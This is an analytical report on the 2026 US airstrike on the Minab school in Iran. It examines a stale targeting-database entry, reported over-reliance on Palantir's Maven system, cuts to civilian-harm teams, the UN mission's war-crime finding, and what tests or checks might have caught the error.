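Staff had probably found the target before the war began. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites American officials who said the air strikes started at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor, who said the school was hit at 10.45. Iran's foreign ministry says it was hit at 11.30. Both times are very soon after the first strikes for a target that staff had only just found.

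### How the record went out of date

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats what officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg about the site and its entry in American databases. The table combines their account with what commercial satellite images showed.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| Originally | Part of a military compound | Revolutionary Guard facility |
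| By about 2017 | Walls and entrances separate the school from the compound | Entry unchanged |
| 2018 | Brightly painted structures, a football field and assembly areas | Entry unchanged |
| 2019 | Changes still visible | An analyst notes them in a separate system; the main entry stays the same |
| February 2026 | A school in session | Still a Revolutionary Guard facility |

Staff used the main database for targeting, so the analyst's note did not reach the record they relied on. The officials have not said publicly whether the analyst could have changed the main entry or had to ask someone else to.

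The New York Times found that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But in early 2019, seven years before the strike, the walls had already stood for about two years and the football field had been visible for about one. The images may have been older than reported, or too poor to show these features. Or someone may have looked at a usable image and failed to recognise a school, in which case a newer image might not have helped.

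*US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. If the story is accurate, the commanders had some notice of the problem. But PressTV belongs to a party to the war, and the reported warnings were about old intelligence in general, not this school in particular.

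### The first day's tempo and Maven's role

In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, but officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalise targets. According to Zee News, preparing proposed target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes.

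Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that American forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data. He was speaking about the whole campaign. The claims about Maven and Minab come from unnamed officials, who said that some Central Command personnel trusted the system too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. It is unclear from their published remarks whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed a record that people had made years before.

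A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike. People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. One unnamed person said that Palantir has since added tools to Maven that review the intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The tools have reportedly found some anomalies, but the person did not say how many or give a false alarm rate.

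No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site before the attack, according to officials involved in the inquiry. These teams map the civilian surroundings of targets and look for ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. According to ProPublica's reporting, reposted by Newswav, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and the command restored only a handful of positions for the Iran campaign.

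### Four explanations

Accounts of the inquiry attribute the strike to human error, reliance on AI, poor data systems and staff cuts. All four explanations could be true, since officials described an accumulation of small failures, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The data failure has the most detailed support, because commercial images confirm the change at the site independently of the officials. It also explains the error without any AI, since a planner using a paper file labeled "Revolutionary Guard facility" could have made the same mistake, much as NATO's planners did with the Chinese embassy in 1999. The error was human as well as technical, because the database could not correct itself and nobody entered the analyst's observation into it over about seven years.

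Over-reliance on AI would explain why the staff did not look again. The evidence for it is weaker because it comes only from unnamed officials describing what their colleagues expected. Officers under investigation may also find it convenient to say they trusted the software. An inquiry could test the claim against messages, training materials and user logs from before the strike.

Palantir's denial and the claim can both be true, because the company described what it was responsible for and the officials described what users expected. If the specification never required Maven to detect old records, Maven could have passed system verification and still failed system validation for staff who had less time to check records themselves. The tools added later suggest that the gap was at least partly fixable, but they do not show that Palantir had broken a contract. Outsiders would need Maven's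 output for the school to check the statement that the software was not at fault.

The staff cuts may not fully explain the failure to identify the school. If ten people had divided 1,000 targets between them over a single eight-hour day, each would have had under five minutes per target. Even the full team might have missed the school unless it had started earlier or first checked the sites with old images. But mapping schools before a war is part of such a team's job, and the cuts made it less likely that anyone would do it. Current and former officials quoted by Asia Times believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the past year, but they were judging American operations in general.

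### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, three experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object, found no evidence of military use and classed the attack as indiscriminate. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence. It wrote that the United States had directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

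Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) counts attacks that are not directed at a known military objective as indiscriminate. An attack on a building whose military use nobody had confirmed could fit that description, even if precise missiles hit the building their planners had chosen, as two did at Minab. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* instead describes a direct attack based on outdated intelligence and an apparent failure to verify the target. The category affects what a prosecutor must prove, because failing to take a feasible precaution is unlawful but not necessarily a war crime.

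Awareness is harder to establish from the published facts. A court can convict only a person, so a prosecutor would have to show who was aware of the risk. The 2019 note is poor evidence of that and points towards negligence, because it was in a system that the targeting staff apparently did not use. The warnings that CNN reportedly described would be much better evidence of recklessness if the people who approved this target saw them and understood that they applied to it. Some courts' rules may require more than recklessness for a conviction.

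Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as a reckless failure of target verification and says the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. He thinks the mission did convincingly establish that Iran committed crimes against humanity against its own population.

American officials rejected the report without addressing how the staff had verified the target. A State Department official said the United States does not recognise the findings as valid, according to Okezone's *Pakar PBB* (2026). The White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Hindustan Times notes that the report is not binding, but prosecutors could use it later. The mission also asked for full compensation for the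 victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site told WBOI in October that the United States had announced no compensation.

### A commander at the site, or an old facility record

According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg gave a different account of the intelligence, citing an old entry for a military facility.

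Both could be right, since the intelligence may have placed the commander somewhere in the compound, and the old entry may have led planners to treat the school as one of the compound's buildings. But the difference affects the legal judgement. A commander may leave within the hour, which is a reason to strike quickly, whereas planners can wait for a new image of a building that has been listed for years. Killing a senior commander could also offer a greater military advantage, which a court would weigh against the expected civilian deaths.

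The number of expected civilian deaths also depended on the old entry. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the school was an unoccupied military facility might have judged the risk to civilians minimal and the attack therefore proportionate. That belief would be hard to reconcile with intelligence that a commander was inside. If the staff expected him there, they had even more reason to find out what the building was and who else was in it.

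The Pentagon's law of war manual, as Lawfare quotes it, applies a good-faith test based on the available information to objects that include civilian schools. American doctrine leaves open whether "available" means available to the United States or to the officer who approved the target. The United States had the analyst's note, but the officer may not have had access to it. If only what appeared on her screen counts, a badly connected database makes an attack easier to defend legally.

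### The unpublished Pentagon report

The full inquiry began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. An official replied for the Pentagon that the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce.

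The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report on the Minab strike by early December. The Army report that the Associated Press obtained on 2 December concerns an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait (The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, 2026). The Army had given the soldiers' families that heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, so the need to protect secrets does not by itself rule out a partial release on Minab.

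A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the Minab report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished. The Senate's draft would also compel release. In mid-October, negotiators were still working on a common text.

### Which checks could have caught the error

The reported error began with an old database entry, so an object-recognition test would probably not have caught it. Such a test measures whether software can tell a school from a barracks in an image. Maven could have labelled every test image correctly while the entry kept the school on the target list. Recognition software would have helped only if someone had run it on a recent image of Minab and compared its label with the entry.

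A test with stale records would have been much more useful. Testers could have taken real sites that had changed from military to civilian use, entered their old descriptions in a copy of the database, and counted how many Maven flagged. If it had flagged none of ten, they could have been 95% confident that it catches fewer than 26% of such records. That would have been enough to warn Central Command not to rely on Maven to catch stale records, and the test would have taken perhaps a few days. It was reasonable to expect such a test before the strike, because staff were using the system with old records and buildings predictably change use. It is unknown whether the testers ran one.

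The test would have exposed a general weakness, but someone would still have had to search the real database for old entries to find this school. Nobody has published how many of the first day's targets had images as old as Minab's.

An exercise with planted errors could have shown whether the staff relied on Maven too much. The organisers could hide 40 outdated records among 1,000 targets, have the staff work at the planned wartime pace, and tell a random half of the teams that Maven does not check the age of its data. If those teams caught many more of the errors, the other teams probably missed them because they assumed Maven did check. If both groups missed most of the errors, the pace or the screen would be a more likely cause, and correcting the assumption would not have been enough to prevent the strike on the school.

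A check against a separate source had the best chance of stopping this attack. Wes Bryant, a former special operations controller who called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that targeting staff treat it as a starting point. He said they then corroborate it with other intelligence and examine the target and the civilians around it in as near to real time as possible. A recent satellite image of the school would have been a separate source, but comparing the old image with the database entry would not have been an independent check if one was based on the other.

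The football field is easy to see once one knows which building to look at, but on 27 February the school was one of more than 1,000 targets and stood next to a real military compound. The time needed for checks therefore has to be counted across all the targets. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of work in the last days before a war, but the entry had been wrong for years, and staff could have spread the checks over months or started with the sites that had the oldest images. The evidence supports the conclusion that a check was feasible and would probably have revealed the walls and the football field, though a hurried reviewer might not have recognised them as a school's.

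An audit of Maven's recommendations during the war would have come too late, because the missiles struck within about two hours of the first attacks. An audit of the target database in peacetime might have helped. If 1% of the entries described civilian sites as military, a random sample of 299 entries would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one of these errors. The sample would probably not have included the school itself, which would have had about a 3% chance of selection in a database of 10,000 sites. But finding even one such error should have prompted a search for others.

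The school strike was a finding of this kind. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Central Command could then have suspended attacks on fixed sites with old images until someone had checked new ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's report that the Pentagon instead delayed its intelligence review. Officials have not disclosed whether any targets struck in the following weeks had the same fault in their records.
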